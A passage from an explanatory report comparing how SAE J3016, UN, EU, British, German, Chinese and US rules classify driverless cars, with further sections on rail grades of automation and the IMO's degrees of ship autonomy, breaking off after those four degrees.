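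The taxi isn't autonomous under ISO/IEC 22989 either, since the passenger sets its goal and the company sets its domain of use. It's harder to decide whether the taxi reaches full automation, which requires it to be capable of performing its entire mission without outside intervention. On a plain reading, advice from the office is outside intervention. If the mission is a single trip, the taxi completes 49 out of 50 without help, but if it's a day's service of a hundred trips, the taxi would usually need help at least once. The company could argue that advice isn't intervention because the software keeps control throughout, but when the car needs advice, it can't continue until someone answers, so "high automation" is easier to defend.

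Both scales therefore rate the taxi "high", for unrelated reasons. It falls short of "full" under SAE J3016 because of the city limits and the snow rule, and under ISO/IEC 22989 because of the calls to the office. If the company improved the software until the cars never needed to call the office, the taxi would reach full automation under ISO/IEC 22989 but stay at Level 4 under J3016. If it instead removed the limits on place and weather but kept the office, the taxi could reach Level 5 under J3016 but would stay at high automation under ISO/IEC 22989.

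Under the robotics vocabularies, the taxi's classification can change from trip to trip. In IEEE 1872, it plays the role of a fully autonomous robot on the 49 trips it completes alone and a semi-autonomous robot on the trip where it asks for advice. The US weapons directive doesn't apply because the taxi doesn't select targets.

Under the British act, a change in staffing could change whether a taxi counts as travelling autonomously, even if the car stayed the same. If the company gave every taxi its own remote watcher, with a live video feed and a brake button, a person would be monitoring the car with a view to immediate intervention, so it would no longer be travelling autonomously. An assessor would therefore need to inspect the remote watchers' office and staff instructions as well as the vehicle.

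## Assigning a level to a driving system

When a carmaker or newspaper gives a car a level from 0 to 5, the number usually comes from J3016, an SAE document that puts driverless taxis at Level 4. An assessor can turn its definitions into five questions for assigning a level. The answers depend on how the maker designed the system to work, not on how well it drives, and this causes much of the argument about the scale.

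The current edition dates from April 2021, and ISO publishes the same text as PAS 22736. According to SAE International's *SAE revises levels of driving automation* (2021), the main changes included a clearer line between Levels 3 and 4 and new terms for remote support. SAE International and ISO began a revision in August 2023, but ISO's catalogue still lists the 2021 text. A separate SAE International document, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Truck and Bus Automated Vehicle Systems* (2025), covers heavy trucks and buses. China uses a national scale, and 天天值得买's *自动驾驶国内新标准即将实施,对比国外标准有何不同?* (2026) reported in June that regulators there had just issued a new version. A level quoted for a car sold in China may therefore not be an SAE level.

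### The six levels

Each level describes how a human driver and the driving system share the dynamic driving task, which is the moment-to-moment work of driving in traffic. The task includes steering, controlling speed, watching the road, responding to what appears there, planning manoeuvres and signalling. It doesn't include deciding whether, when and where to travel, so letting the passenger pick the destination doesn't lower the taxi's level.

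| Level and name | Steering and speed | Watching the road and responding | Fallback | Operating conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, no driving automation | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
| 1, driver assistance | System does one, driver the other | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 2, partial driving automation | System | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 3, conditional driving automation | System | System | A person ready to take over | Limited |
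| 4, high driving automation | System | System | System | Limited |
| 5, full driving automation | System | System | System | Unlimited |

SAE International calls Level 1 and 2 systems driver support features. From Level 3 up, the system performs the whole dynamic driving task while it is on, and SAE calls it an automated driving system (ADS).

A level applies to a feature, not to the whole car, so one car might offer adaptive cruise control at Level 1, a motorway assistant at Level 2, a traffic-jam feature at Level 3 and valet parking at Level 4. When all of these features are off, the car is at Level 0.

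### Five questions in order

J3016 contains a flow chart for assigning a level. A consortium of six carmakers, including Ford, Toyota and Volkswagen, drew a similar one in research for NHTSA that also informed SAE's work. Tellis, in *Automated Vehicle Research (AVR) Project Deliverables*, worded the consortium's questions roughly like this:

1. Does the feature steer or control speed continuously, in response to what is around the car? If not, it is at Level 0.
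2. Does it do both at once? If not, Level 1.
3. Does a driver have to supervise it in normal operation? If so, Level 2.
4. Does it rely on a driver to take over when it isn't operating normally? If so, Level 3.
5. Does it work only in certain conditions? If so, Level 4. If not, Level 5.

A system must act continuously and respond to its surroundings to rank above Level 0. Automatic emergency braking acts only for a moment, so it is at Level 0. Ordinary cruise control can hold a speed for hours, but it is also at Level 0 because it doesn't react to the car ahead. Adaptive cruise control keeps a gap to the car ahead, so it qualifies for Level 1.

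Features can also combine to reach a higher level. Tellis, Engelman and colleagues (2016), in *Automated Vehicle Research for Enhanced Safety*, gave the example of a driver who switches on Level 1 adaptive cruise control and Level 1 lane centring together. The combination is Level 2 because the car then steers and controls its speed at the same time.

Supervision separates Level 2 from Level 3. A Level 2 feature may miss hazards, so the driver has to keep watching for them. At Level 3 the person may look away but must remain "receptive", meaning able to notice a request to take over. SAE International illustrates the difference between being receptive and monitoring with a fire alarm, which people can hear without having monitored it beforehand.

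A Level 4 system must handle its own fallback every time. If a feature can pull onto a clear shoulder by itself but needs the driver where the road has no shoulder, it is still at Level 3.

A driving system that asks a person to take over can still be Level 4. For example, a Level 4 motorway feature may alert the person in the driver's seat that the motorway is about to end. If that person is asleep, the car brings itself to a minimal risk condition. In the previous edition, SAE International's *J3016 201806* (2018), a Level 4 system could issue a "request to intervene", but the 2021 edition reserves that phrase for Level 3. An assessor who finds a takeover alert in a manual should check what the car does when nobody responds.

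A Level 5 system must work on any road and in any weather that a typically skilled driver could reasonably manage, at least within its region of the world. It may still stop for a flood or a white-out, because a human driver would have to stop too.

The level alone is a poor measure of how hard a system was to build. SAE points out that people movers and airport shuttles have run at Level 4 for decades, on fixed courses behind barriers. A Level 3 feature for open roads in bad weather is much harder to engineer. An accurate description of a system below Level 5 therefore gives both its level and its operational design domain, a pair that SAE calls a "usage specification".

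### A motorway assistant, a traffic-jam feature and a taxi

Suppose a motorway assistant steers and keeps its distance from other cars, and according to the manual, the driver must watch the road at all times. The assistant is at Level 2 because it controls steering and speed together but needs supervision. It stays at Level 2 even if the driver neglects to supervise it and reads messages instead. It also stays at Level 2 if the car brakes to a halt when the driver stops responding, as some Level 2 cars do.

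A traffic-jam feature does all the driving in slow motorway traffic. When the jam clears, it asks the driver to take over and keeps driving for ten seconds. The driver may read until asked to take over, but the feature relies on the driver for fallback, so it is at Level 3. The driver must also react to obvious faults without waiting for a request. SAE expects the driver to notice a burst tyre that pulls the car to one side, but not missing glass in a door mirror, which doesn't affect how the system drives.

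If the driver doesn't respond, the car may stop in its lane with the hazard lights on. SAE calls this a "failure mitigation strategy" and attributes it to the vehicle instead of the ADS, so the feature stays at Level 3. But stopping in lane can also be the minimal risk condition that a Level 4 system must reach by itself. Two features could therefore behave the same way on the road but have different levels, because one maker designed the stop as the system's own fallback and the other designed it as a last resort.

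The driverless taxi drives unsupervised and handles its own fallback, and the advice from the office doesn't affect its level. If the company relied on the office staff to take over driving after a fault, the taxi would be Level 3, even with nobody in the front seats. Earlier editions limited vehicles built only for driverless operation to Levels 4 and 5, but the 2021 edition allows this arrangement at Level 3.

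The snow rule keeps the taxi out of Level 5 if a skilled driver could manage in that snow, but the city boundary alone might not. SAE would assign Level 5 to a system that can drive anywhere in the United States but stops at the border for legal or business reasons. A taxi company could argue that its city boundary is also a business decision, and an outsider would struggle to check whether the software could drive beyond it.

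### Why SAE reserves "full" for Level 5

Under J3016, a low-speed Level 4 service confined to one city centre is not "full automation". SAE reserves that term for Level 5 because only a Level 5 system could let people who can't drive travel almost anywhere, as a car does for people with a licence.

J3016 names no existing system that belongs at Level 5, and SAE concedes that the requirement, taken literally, might be impossible to meet. The German federal highway research institute's earlier scale, from which SAE took most of its levels, had no equivalent. SAE added Level 5 as the counterpart of Level 0, so that the scale runs from no automation to automation without limits. The category is useful even if no system qualifies, because it means a company can't call its service "full driving automation" under J3016 merely because the cars have no drivers.

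Another reason SAE advises against "autonomous" is that people use the word inconsistently. Some mean Level 5 and some mean any level, while some American state laws use it for roughly Level 3 and above. Lawyers associate autonomy with self-government, whereas a driving system follows its algorithms and its users' commands. SAE also discourages "automated vehicle", because the system automates driving rather than the vehicle, and many such cars also have human drivers. It prefers "Level 4 ADS-equipped vehicle" for a car that has the system and "Level 4 ADS-operated vehicle" for one that the system is driving at the time.

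### The maker's intention and the prototype

All five answers come from the system's design. SAE International says no set of tests could conclusively establish a feature's level, so the maker normally assigns it from knowledge of the design, development and testing. A thousand trips without a takeover wouldn't show whether the designers expected someone to be ready to take over. By the same reasoning, a Level 5 system is still Level 5 if it meets one road it can't handle.

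The levels are also discrete. SAE rejects "Level 2.5" and "partial Level 4" because a fraction would make it unclear who has which job. It calls the levels "nominal", meaning that Level 4 isn't better or more sophisticated than Level 3. This is a sound warning against treating the number as a grade, but it somewhat overstates the point, since SAE also writes of a "step-wise progression through the levels", and each step takes a job away from the person or removes a limit.

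Because J3016 is only a vocabulary, an assessor cannot call a feature "non-compliant" or "unsafe" just because it fails the definition of Level 4. A feature fails that definition if, for example, it sometimes needs a remote person to perform the fallback.

Under J3016, a prototype has the level of the product that the company intends to put into service. Suppose the taxi company is still developing its software and puts an employee in the driver's seat to watch the road and brake whenever the software makes a mistake. The prototype is at Level 4 because the employee is there only for testing, although answering the five questions from what happens in the car would give Level 2.

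The rule is practical because, without it, the same software would jump from Level 2 to Level 4 when the employee got out. But the level then describes what the system is intended to do, and whether the employee is paying attention matters more to a pedestrian in front of the prototype. A fair description would be "a prototype of a Level 4 system, supervised by a test driver".

The rule does not extend to a car that customers already own. Suppose a company sells a feature whose manual tells owners to watch the road, and promises that a later software update will let them sleep. Under J3016, the design and the user instructions together determine the roles, and both currently require the owner to supervise. The feature on sale is therefore Level 2, and the promised one would need its own assessment.

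### How much freedom this gives makers

One objection to assigning levels by design intent is that manufacturers choose their own. They may overstate the level to impress investors, or understate it to avoid rules that apply only to automated driving systems. Mobility Engineering's *U.S. DoT Chooses SAE J3016 for Vehicle-Autonomy Policy Guidance* reports that under the US government's 2016 policy, manufacturers were to determine the level of both test and production vehicles, and NHTSA would review the result and tell them if it disagreed.

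SAE's defence that nobody can measure a level has some support from the carmakers' consortium, which drafted test methods only for Level 2. Tellis reported that the possibilities from Level 3 up were "virtually unlimited". Carmakers benefit from that conclusion, but it is plausible, because a test can show what a car did in chosen situations but not whether the driver or the system was supposed to act in all the others.

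An outsider can still catch a false claim. For example, a system is not Level 3 if its manual says the driver must pay constant attention, or Level 4 if office staff must take over after a fault. Tellis and colleagues proposed that manufacturers fill in a standard form for each feature, giving its level, how it operates and the situations suitable for testing. They acknowledged that the form depends on self-reporting, but it gives a tester specific claims to check, which a regulator who receives only the level number does not have.

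### What Level 3 asks of people

S&P Global criticised SAE's account of Level 3 as "vague and abstract" because it doesn't explain what drivers may do while the system is driving. The criticism is largely fair. J3016 requires the user to stay receptive and the system to keep driving for "at least several seconds" after a request to take over, but it doesn't list permitted activities or set a fixed time for the handover.

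Tellis and colleagues expected a Level 3 driver's attention to be on something other than driving. They warned that if the driver responded too late, the system might not always be able to reach a minimal risk condition, which could put people at risk. In the project slides, Tellis wrote that a way to bring such a driver's attention back to the road "requires invention".

So the carmakers who helped to shape the scale recognised the problem years ago. SAE can reply that it defines Level 3 without recommending it, and that the design would exist even if nobody had given it a number. This answers the complaint about the definition, but experiments are needed to show whether a particular driver can take over in time.

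### Sorting by the person's job

The engineer Philip Koopman (2021), in *A Driver-Centric User’s Guide to Vehicle Automation Modes*, blamed much of the public confusion about the levels on their engineering point of view. That view reflects the history of SAE J3016, which, according to *SAE J3016 as a Learning Device for the Driving Automation Community* (2024), began by giving engineers common terms and only later expanded to recognise human roles. But SAE's stated aims for J3016 include being useful in the media and public discourse, so a poor fit for drivers counts against it by SAE's own aims. Specialists also make mistakes with it, and Koopman's *SAE J3016 User Guide* (2021) warns that much of what people write about the levels is inaccurate or misleading.

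Koopman's alternative divides responsibility into driving, driving safety and other safety matters, such as whether passengers wear seat belts. In "assistive" mode, the person is responsible for all three. In "supervised" mode, the car steers and controls its speed, but the person remains responsible for driving safety. In "automated" mode, the person is responsible only for the other safety matters, and in "autonomous" mode, nobody in the car is responsible for any of the three. Koopman argued in *We're Using the Wrong Tools to Educate Drivers About Vehicle Automation* (2021) that any scheme for informing consumers should be clear from a single picture, which J3016 is not.

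Mobileye, a company that makes driver-assistance technology, sorts cars by whether drivers must keep their hands on the wheel and their eyes on the road, with a separate category for cars that need no driver. A motorway assistant that requires hands on the wheel is therefore in a different category from one that doesn't. Both are Level 2 under J3016, whose levels don't depend on whether the driver's hands are on the wheel.

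Both alternatives merge Levels 4 and 5, so they avoid the nearly empty category but don't distinguish a taxi confined to one city from a car that goes everywhere. They also help less with the traffic-jam feature than they first appear to, because drivers can learn from the phrase "eyes off" alone that they may stop watching, but not that they must stay awake for a request to take over.

The two approaches classify the prototype differently. Under J3016 it belongs with the finished taxi, because the company intends both to work without a driver. If systems are sorted by who is responsible for driving safety today, the prototype belongs with the motorway assistant, because both depend on a person watching the road. A buyer comparing future products may prefer SAE's classification, but a city deciding who must be in the car during tests needs the one based on current responsibility.

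## Finding the legal category of a driverless vehicle

Few laws use all six SAE levels. Legislators mainly need to decide whether the person in the driver's seat may stop watching the road, and whether anyone has to sit there. The differences between Levels 0 and 1 and between Levels 4 and 5 don't affect either decision. Most laws therefore set only one or two thresholds, which are near the boundaries between Levels 2 and 3 and between Levels 3 and 4 but don't always match them exactly.

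A vehicle's legal category can affect who counts as the driver, who is liable for a crash and what approval the vehicle needs. Different laws often govern these matters, so a car can pass a UN or EU technical test in a country whose traffic law still requires a driver.

### Two kinds of feature in the UN rules

On 24 June 2026 the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a UN body, voted for two texts with the same technical requirements. UN Regulation No. 185 falls under a 1958 agreement whose members recognise each other's type approvals. Global Technical Regulation (GTR) No. 26 falls under a 1998 agreement that has no mutual recognition. CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* explains that the United States, Canada and China are outside the 1958 agreement.

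Both texts define an ADS as a system that can perform the whole driving task. AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS*, an article from a vehicle-security company, quotes the definition as hardware and software "capable of continuously performing the entire Dynamic Driving Task". GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle rulemaking, quotes the UN definition of that task as "the real-time operational and tactical functions required to operate the vehicle". As in J3016, the task does not include choosing the destination.

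A system that needs the driver for any of this is driver assistance, even if it steers well. The UN regulation on driver assistance, published on EUR-Lex, explains that only an automated driving system (ADS) may let the driver disengage. With driver assistance, the driver remains responsible for controlling the car.

The new rules then sort ADS features into two kinds. An ADSF-1 feature needs a fallback user, a person who takes over driving when the system signals them to. An ADSF-2 feature does not need a fallback user.

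ADSF-1 looks like Level 3, and ADSF-2 like Levels 4 and 5 combined, but the match is only approximate. If the fallback user doesn't respond, an ADSF-1 feature must bring the car to a mitigated risk condition, the UN's term for a minimal risk condition. J3016 doesn't require this of a Level 3 system. The UN fallback user must also be inside the vehicle, according to *Automated Driving Roles*, a glossary of legal roles on NewlyPossible.org. J3016 allows a Level 3 system's fallback user to be elsewhere, such as in an office.

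A taxi that relied on office staff to take over driving after a fault would therefore be Level 3 but couldn't be ADSF-1, because the staff are not in the car. It could be ADSF-2 only if the car could also reach a mitigated risk condition without them. UN experts are still working on arrangements like this. According to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), Britain proposed in October 2026 that remote support be sorted into termination, fleet management, assistance and driving, and asked the experts to agree on definitions.

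UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* calls the UN's new rules the first global regulations for "fully autonomous driving systems". This is misleading because the rules also cover ADSF-1, so a car that complies with them may still need somebody awake in the driver's seat.

### Voted in June, not yet in force

Regulation 185 is still legally a draft. In a notice dated 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave the 62 parties to the 1958 agreement six months to object. The regulation takes effect at the end of that period unless more than one-fifth of them, meaning at least 13, object. That schedule matches the January 2027 date a UN official gave the news agency AFP (carried by CTV News), but not UN News's estimate of roughly one month.

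No country applies Regulation 185 yet, so a manufacturer that advertises an approval under it in December 2026 is either wrong or premature. Once in force, the regulation will bind every party except those that have given notice that they disagree with it or don't intend to apply it from the date it enters into force. It covers cars, buses, trucks and light four-wheeled vehicles, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

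The global technical regulation has a different status, because registration alone gives it no legal force in any country. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) reproduces the session report, which records that twelve parties, including the United States, China, the EU, Japan and the United Kingdom, voted on 24 June to enter it in the UN's registry. Albania, Azerbaijan and Tunisia abstained. According to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), each country then starts its own process to adopt all or part of the regulation, or gives written notice that it can't.

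The boundary between the two kinds of feature may become clearer. The official guidance on interpreting both texts is due for a vote in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026).

Technical rules like these don't determine who the driver is. A separate treaty, the 1968 convention on road traffic, requires every moving vehicle to have a driver. Under its newer Article 34 bis, that requirement counts as met while an ADS drives in compliance with the rules, but *Automated Driving Roles* points out that this doesn't make the ADS the driver. Each country still has to decide who is responsible for the car.

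### "Automated" and "fully automated" in the EU

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2019/2144* (2019) defines two categories. An "automated vehicle" can "move autonomously for certain periods of time without continuous driver supervision", but "driver intervention is still expected or required". A "fully automated vehicle" moves autonomously "without any driver supervision". A car with only Level 2 features is neither, because its driver must always supervise.

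A vehicle's category determines what equipment it needs and how it is approved. An automated vehicle needs a system that checks whether the driver can take over, and a fully automated one doesn't. The European Commission intended to cover automated vehicles through an older UN regulation, No. 157, on automated lane keeping. Fully automated vehicles have their own rules in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which applies to three uses: carrying people or goods in a predefined area, carrying them on a fixed route between two points, and valet parking.

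Fully automated vehicles in the EU regulation include "dual mode vehicles", which have a driver's seat and can be driven manually or run in a mode that needs no supervision. An ordinary car that people drive to the garage and leave to park itself can therefore be a fully automated vehicle in EU law, although J3016 would describe it as a car with one Level 4 feature.

A car that lets its owner sleep on the motorway is harder to classify. It fits the definition of "fully automated" because it needs no supervision while the driver sleeps. But a dual mode vehicle may switch modes only at a standstill, so the owner couldn't turn the feature on at 110 km/h, and a private motorway trip doesn't fit easily into the three uses. The car can therefore meet the definition and still have no practical route to approval under the 2022 rules.

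Fully automated vehicles have so far reached the EU market through a small-series scheme, which limits each type to 1,500 registrations a year. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) prepared for lifting that limit, starting with valet parking. It also dropped the requirement that parking take place in "predefined" facilities and set a top speed of 30 km/h.

The 2022 regulation allows for people in supporting roles. An "on-board operator" or a "remote intervention operator" may, for instance, confirm a manoeuvre that the stationary vehicle proposes, or change the route, but neither may drive. Member states decide who is liable and who may run a service, so a taxi company can't tell from an EU type approval whom a court will hold responsible.

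### Britain's self-driving test

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 classifies vehicles mainly by whether a person has to monitor them. A vehicle passes the "self-driving test" if its makers intend one of its features to let it travel autonomously, without anyone monitoring it or its surroundings in order to intervene immediately, and if it can do so safely and legally. J3016 assigns levels by intention alone, so a feature that is meant to drive the vehicle but does it badly still has a level, even though the vehicle fails the British test.

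The Act divides features above that line into those that need a "user-in-charge" and those that don't. A user-in-charge is someone who is in a position to control the car but isn't controlling it, and who must take over when the car issues a "transition demand". While the feature is driving, they are generally immune from prosecution for the way the car drives. They are still responsible for matters such as insurance, and they become responsible for the driving once the time allowed for the handover runs out.

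Responsibility for the driving moves to a company called the authorised self-driving entity. The company faces civil sanctions, and regulators can suspend or withdraw its authorisation. Where there is no user-in-charge, a licensed operator must also detect and deal with problems during the journey. One company could hold both roles, but the duties are different.

Under a 2018 act, the insurer pays the victim directly when an insured vehicle on the government's list causes a crash while driving itself. Injured people therefore don't have to work out which company was at fault. The insurer can then try to recover the money from whoever was responsible, including the manufacturer.

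*Automated Driving Roles* lists the Act as enacted but its full authorisation scheme as not yet in operation. In the meantime, a pilot scheme offers permits for driverless passenger services. A permit can relax taxi or bus rules, but it doesn't make its holder an authorised self-driving entity.

### The traffic-jam feature and the taxi

The Level 3 traffic-jam feature and the one-city driverless taxi would fall into these categories:

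| Law | Traffic-jam feature | Driverless taxi |
|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 185, once in force | ADSF-1 | ADSF-2 |
| EU Regulation 2019/2144 | Automated vehicle | Fully automated vehicle |
| UK Automated Vehicles Act 2024, once the scheme starts | Self-driving, with a user-in-charge | Self-driving, with no user-in-charge |

These are the likely results, but the traffic-jam feature could miss two of them because of details. When its driver doesn't respond, the car stops in its lane. J3016 accepts this at Level 3 as a last resort outside the ADS, whereas the UN rules require the ADS itself to make the stop. *ADS guidance and interpretation* (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026) summarises guidance SAE proposed in April 2026, under which both kinds of feature must aim for a safe location that complies with traffic rules after leaving their operating conditions. Because the jam has just cleared, stopping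 in a motorway lane may not meet this requirement.

A Level 3 driver must react to an obvious fault, such as a burst tyre, even if the system hasn't issued a demand. This is hard to reconcile with the British test, which requires that no person be monitoring "the vehicle" or its surroundings. The Law Commissions, whose 2022 report led to the Act, also thought that a user-in-charge should have to respond only to a clear demand. SAE would answer that noticing the car lurch isn't monitoring. A cautious manufacturer would avoid the argument by having the car detect the burst tyre and issue the demand itself.

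The taxi is easier to classify. None of the three laws requires a vehicle to operate in all conditions, so its city boundary and snow rule don't disqualify it. In the EU, it fits the "predefined area" use. The office staff would be remote intervention operators, which restricts how they may help. When a road worker waves the waiting taxi through a red light, the taxi can propose to go and the staff can confirm. The regulation provides for manoeuvres devised by the staff only at up to 6 km/h, to clear the taxi out of the way after an emergency stop.

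After passing the EU test, the company could still register no more than 1,500 vehicles of that type a year, and it would need any permission the member state requires for the service.

### Germany has a "fully automated" car with a driver

German traffic law uses "fully automated" differently from EU law. Since 2017, the Road Traffic Act has covered "highly or fully automated" driving functions, whose user may turn away from the traffic but must stay alert enough to take back control when the car signals or when circumstances obviously require it. The person who switches on such a function remains the driver. A car with a fully automated function under German law may therefore be only "automated" under EU law, so translating *vollautomatisiert* literally will mislead readers who use the EU's definitions.

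German law added a driverless category in 2021 under the name "autonomous driving function". The vehicle operates without a driver in an approved area, under a *Technische Aufsicht*, or technical supervisor. The supervisor must be a human, and can switch the vehicle off and approve manoeuvres that it proposes. The supervisor doesn't have to watch each vehicle continuously and mostly acts when a vehicle sends a signal. A German taxi with a technical supervisor can therefore be unsupervised under the narrow definition of supervision, which is watching in order to step in at once.

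The required approvals also change. The federal motor transport authority must grant the vehicle an operating permit, and the authority responsible under state law must approve the area where it will run.

The *Halter*, the person or company that keeps the vehicle for its own account, is liable for injuries regardless of fault, whether the car is ordinary or driverless. A human driver is also liable unless they can show that they weren't at fault. When the car has no driver, the victim can still claim against the Halter, who must also have insurance covering the technical supervisor. The law doubles the usual ceiling on the Halter's no-fault liability for deaths and injuries, to €10 million, when an automated or autonomous function caused the crash.

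Germany regulates remote driving under separate trial rules, which run from December 2025 to November 2030. Under these rules, anyone who steers a car remotely counts as its driver. A taxi company's employee could therefore change legal roles during a shift, from technical supervisor when approving a manoeuvre to driver when steering.

### China's voluntary scale and its mandatory standard

China has kept a six-level scale in GB/T 40429, a recommended national standard. The mandatory standard for automated driving, GB 44721-2026, sets safety requirements for Levels 3 and 4. The legally important boundary is therefore between Levels 2 and 3, although manufacturers still need the scale to determine which side a vehicle is on.

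The two documents differ on where the fallback person can be. In the 2021 edition of GB/T 40429, a Level 3 user who is ready to take over may be inside or outside the vehicle. GB 44721 defines the fallback user as someone inside the vehicle, as the UN rules do. This similarity is probably deliberate. According to GlobalAutoRegs' record of a UN working party session in January 2026, China's representative said the national regulation built on the UN draft and added more detailed provisions.

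On the Chinese scale, a driverless vehicle has a dispatcher instead of a driver, who sends the vehicle out but takes no part in driving it. Under the more cautious national pilot programme, a carmaker must apply together with the company that will use the vehicles, and a safety operator must monitor them and intervene as the approved plan requires. A Level 4 taxi can therefore still need a person to monitor it as a condition of its permit.

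Cities' liability rules go further than the national ones. Under Shenzhen's 2022 regulation, the driver, if there is one, pays for damage from a crash. If a fully automated car has no driver, the owner or manager pays and can then claim against the manufacturer if a defect caused the crash.

### The United States, where states decide who is driving

A maker of driverless taxis in the United States certifies its own vehicles and doesn't need federal approval of its driving software. NHTSA mostly acts after the vehicles are on the road, through investigations and enforcement. Consumer Reports (2026), a consumer group, objected that adding a safety case to this arrangement without independent review would leave the maker to decide whether its own system was safe enough.

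The federal standards unintentionally distinguish between driverless vehicles with and without a steering control, because they generally define the driver as the occupant sitting immediately behind it. A driverless taxi converted from an ordinary car still has a driver's seat, but one built without a steering wheel has no seat that fits the definition. In 2016, NHTSA interpreted the standards for a Google design without a steering wheel by treating the self-driving system as the driver. The interpretation applied only to that design and did not change the general definition.

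NHTSA has since studied how 81 of its standards apply to unusual designs, as its *Notice and Request for Comment* describes. People who answered an earlier request for comment had complained about requirements for manual controls, according to *Federal Vehicle Safety at Midyear* (2026), a review by the law firm Covington. In July 2026, NHTSA also began work on new guidance for automated driving. The guidance will be voluntary, and comments stay open until at least July 2027, so federal law is unlikely to provide a British-style test soon.

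NHTSA's standing order on crash reports covers certain crashes involving Level 2 systems as well as ADS, so a maker can't avoid this federal duty by describing a feature as driver assistance.

States regulate drivers, and they have reached different answers about who the driver is. *Automated Driving Roles* gives these rules:

| State | Who is the operator while the ADS drives? |
|---|---|
| California | The person in the driver's seat or, if it is empty, whoever causes the technology to engage |
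| Nevada | Whoever causes the technology to engage, in the car or elsewhere |
| Florida | The ADS itself, for traffic law, whether or not a person is present |
| Texas | The ADS itself, including for traffic law |

If a person reads while software drives the car through a traffic jam, California treats that person as the operator, whereas Florida gives that role to the software. Naming software as the operator doesn't determine who pays a traffic fine. Texas generally sends the citation to the vehicle's owner or to the company authorised to run the service. The operator under traffic law isn't necessarily the party that a court would hold liable for an injury.

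Permit rules also differ between states. Texas passed a law in 2025 requiring companies to get state authorisation before carrying passengers or goods commercially without a human driver. California has separate permits for testing with a driver, testing without one and deployment to the public. J3016 puts both a finished driverless taxi and a prototype supervised by an employee in the driver's seat at Level 4. California's permits usefully separate the two, because the prototype runs under the permit for testing with a driver and the company needs a different one to operate it without that employee.

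## Classifying trains, ships, aircraft and working machines

Rail, shipping, aviation and heavy machinery have their own categories, and none of them uses the SAE levels. Most of these schemes developed around one group of workers that engineers hoped to do without, such as train drivers or ships' crews. The top category therefore tends to mean that those workers are gone, and an assessor needs other information to identify the people who remain in control rooms and offices.

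### Rail: "driverless" is not the top grade

Railways use grades of automation, shortened to GOA, which run from 0 to 4. Two standards from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) matter here. IEC 62290-1 covers the control systems of urban lines and uses the grades to describe them; IEC (2025) replaced its 2014 edition with a third. IEC 62267 sets safety requirements for automated urban lines. Britain's rail safety regulator, in the Office of Rail and Road's *Goal-setting Principles for Railway Health and Safety* (2024), reproduces a table from the 2009 European edition of IEC 62267 that divides the work function by function. In shortened form:

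| Function | GOA0, on-sight | GOA1, non-automated | GOA2, semi-automated | GOA3, driverless | GOA4, unattended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping trains apart | Staff | System | System | System | System |
| Keeping to a safe speed | Staff | Staff, partly supervised by the system | System | System | System |
| Accelerating and braking | Staff | Staff | Staff | System | System |
| Avoiding obstacles and people | Staff | Staff | Staff | System | System |
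| Working the doors, checking it is safe to start | Staff | Staff | Staff | Staff or system | System |
| Putting the train into service, watching its condition | Staff | Staff | Staff | Staff | System |
| Detecting and handling emergencies | Staff | Staff | Staff | Staff | System, control-centre staff or both |

"Staff" here means that staff are responsible, even if equipment does the work. On many GOA2 lines, a computer runs the motors and brakes between stations while the driver watches the track, which is roughly the arrangement in a Level 2 car.

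The name "driverless" can mislead, because a train in this grade (GOA3, one below the top) still has a member of railway staff on board. Gurnik, Matowicki and Novak (2026), engineers working on automation for regional lines, describe this person as an attendant who deals with emergencies and doors. London's Docklands Light Railway, which opened in 1987, is nominally GOA3, although its designers made it technically capable of running unattended. Its grade reflects how the railway operates the trains, whereas the SAE level of a car's driving feature reflects what its designers intended the feature to do.

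Techniques de l'Ingénieur, a French technical encyclopedia, describes GOA4 as fully automated driving "with no human intervention or supervision". The last row of the table contradicts this, because control-centre staff may still handle emergencies. The British guidance also gives them other tasks. If obstacle detection stops a train, it should continue only after a competent person has recorded the suspected cause, how it was resolved and that it is safe to proceed, and has authorised the train to move. The same applies when the doors have failed to close after a set number of attempts. "Unattended" therefore refers only to the absence of staff on board, and people elsewhere may still intervene in the train's operation.

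### Why a metro could do it in the 1980s

Kobe in Japan opened an unattended line in 1981 and Lille in France followed in 1983. By March 2018 the International Association of Public Transport (UITP) counted 64 fully automated metro lines in 42 cities, with 1,026 km of track. The total is now well above that, since Riyadh alone has added six lines and about 176 km.

Driving a metro train is easier to automate than driving on a street. The train can't steer, so its route depends on the points, which the signalling system sets. That system also keeps trains apart, as it did long before trains became driverless (the table lists this function from GOA1 upward). The main remaining risk is hitting something or someone. A railway can deal with much of that risk by building walls, which do a good part of the job that cameras do in a driverless taxi. At platforms, the Office of Rail and Road lets operators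 either detect obstacles along the whole gap between train and platform and on the track ahead, or fit platform barriers and check only the track ahead and the narrow space between the barrier and the train.

Stopping is also simpler. A metro train is usually safe once it brakes to a halt, because the signals hold back the train behind it. A burning train in a tunnel is an exception, and the British guidance has separate provisions for fires and evacuation.

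Main-line railways are a fair test of this explanation, since they have level crossings, open fields and trains from many companies. GOA4 is ordinary on metros but still experimental on much of the rest of the network, where the specifications for the top grades are unfinished. The European Union Agency for Railways' *ERTMS/ATO Operational Requirements* (2024), which specifies automatic train operation under Europe's common signalling system, has agreed requirements for GOA1 and GOA2 but includes those for GOA3 and GOA4 only "for information". In 2026, Gurnik and colleagues were still contributing results to the GOA3 and GOA4 specifications from a demonstrator that has to perceive the track and establish its own position.

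The grade doesn't record this difference. SAE would require stating the train's operational design domain alongside its level, and a description of a GOA4 train should likewise mention the fenced track, the platform barriers and the control centre.

### Ships: four degrees, and a code that dropped them

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, drew up four degrees of autonomy in 2018 so that it could check which of its treaties would cause trouble for crewless ships:

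1. Some processes are automated, and seafarers on board are ready to take control.
2. People elsewhere control the ship, and seafarers are on board.
3. People elsewhere control the ship, and no seafarers are on board.
4. The ship is "fully autonomous": its operating system makes decisions and determines actions by itself.

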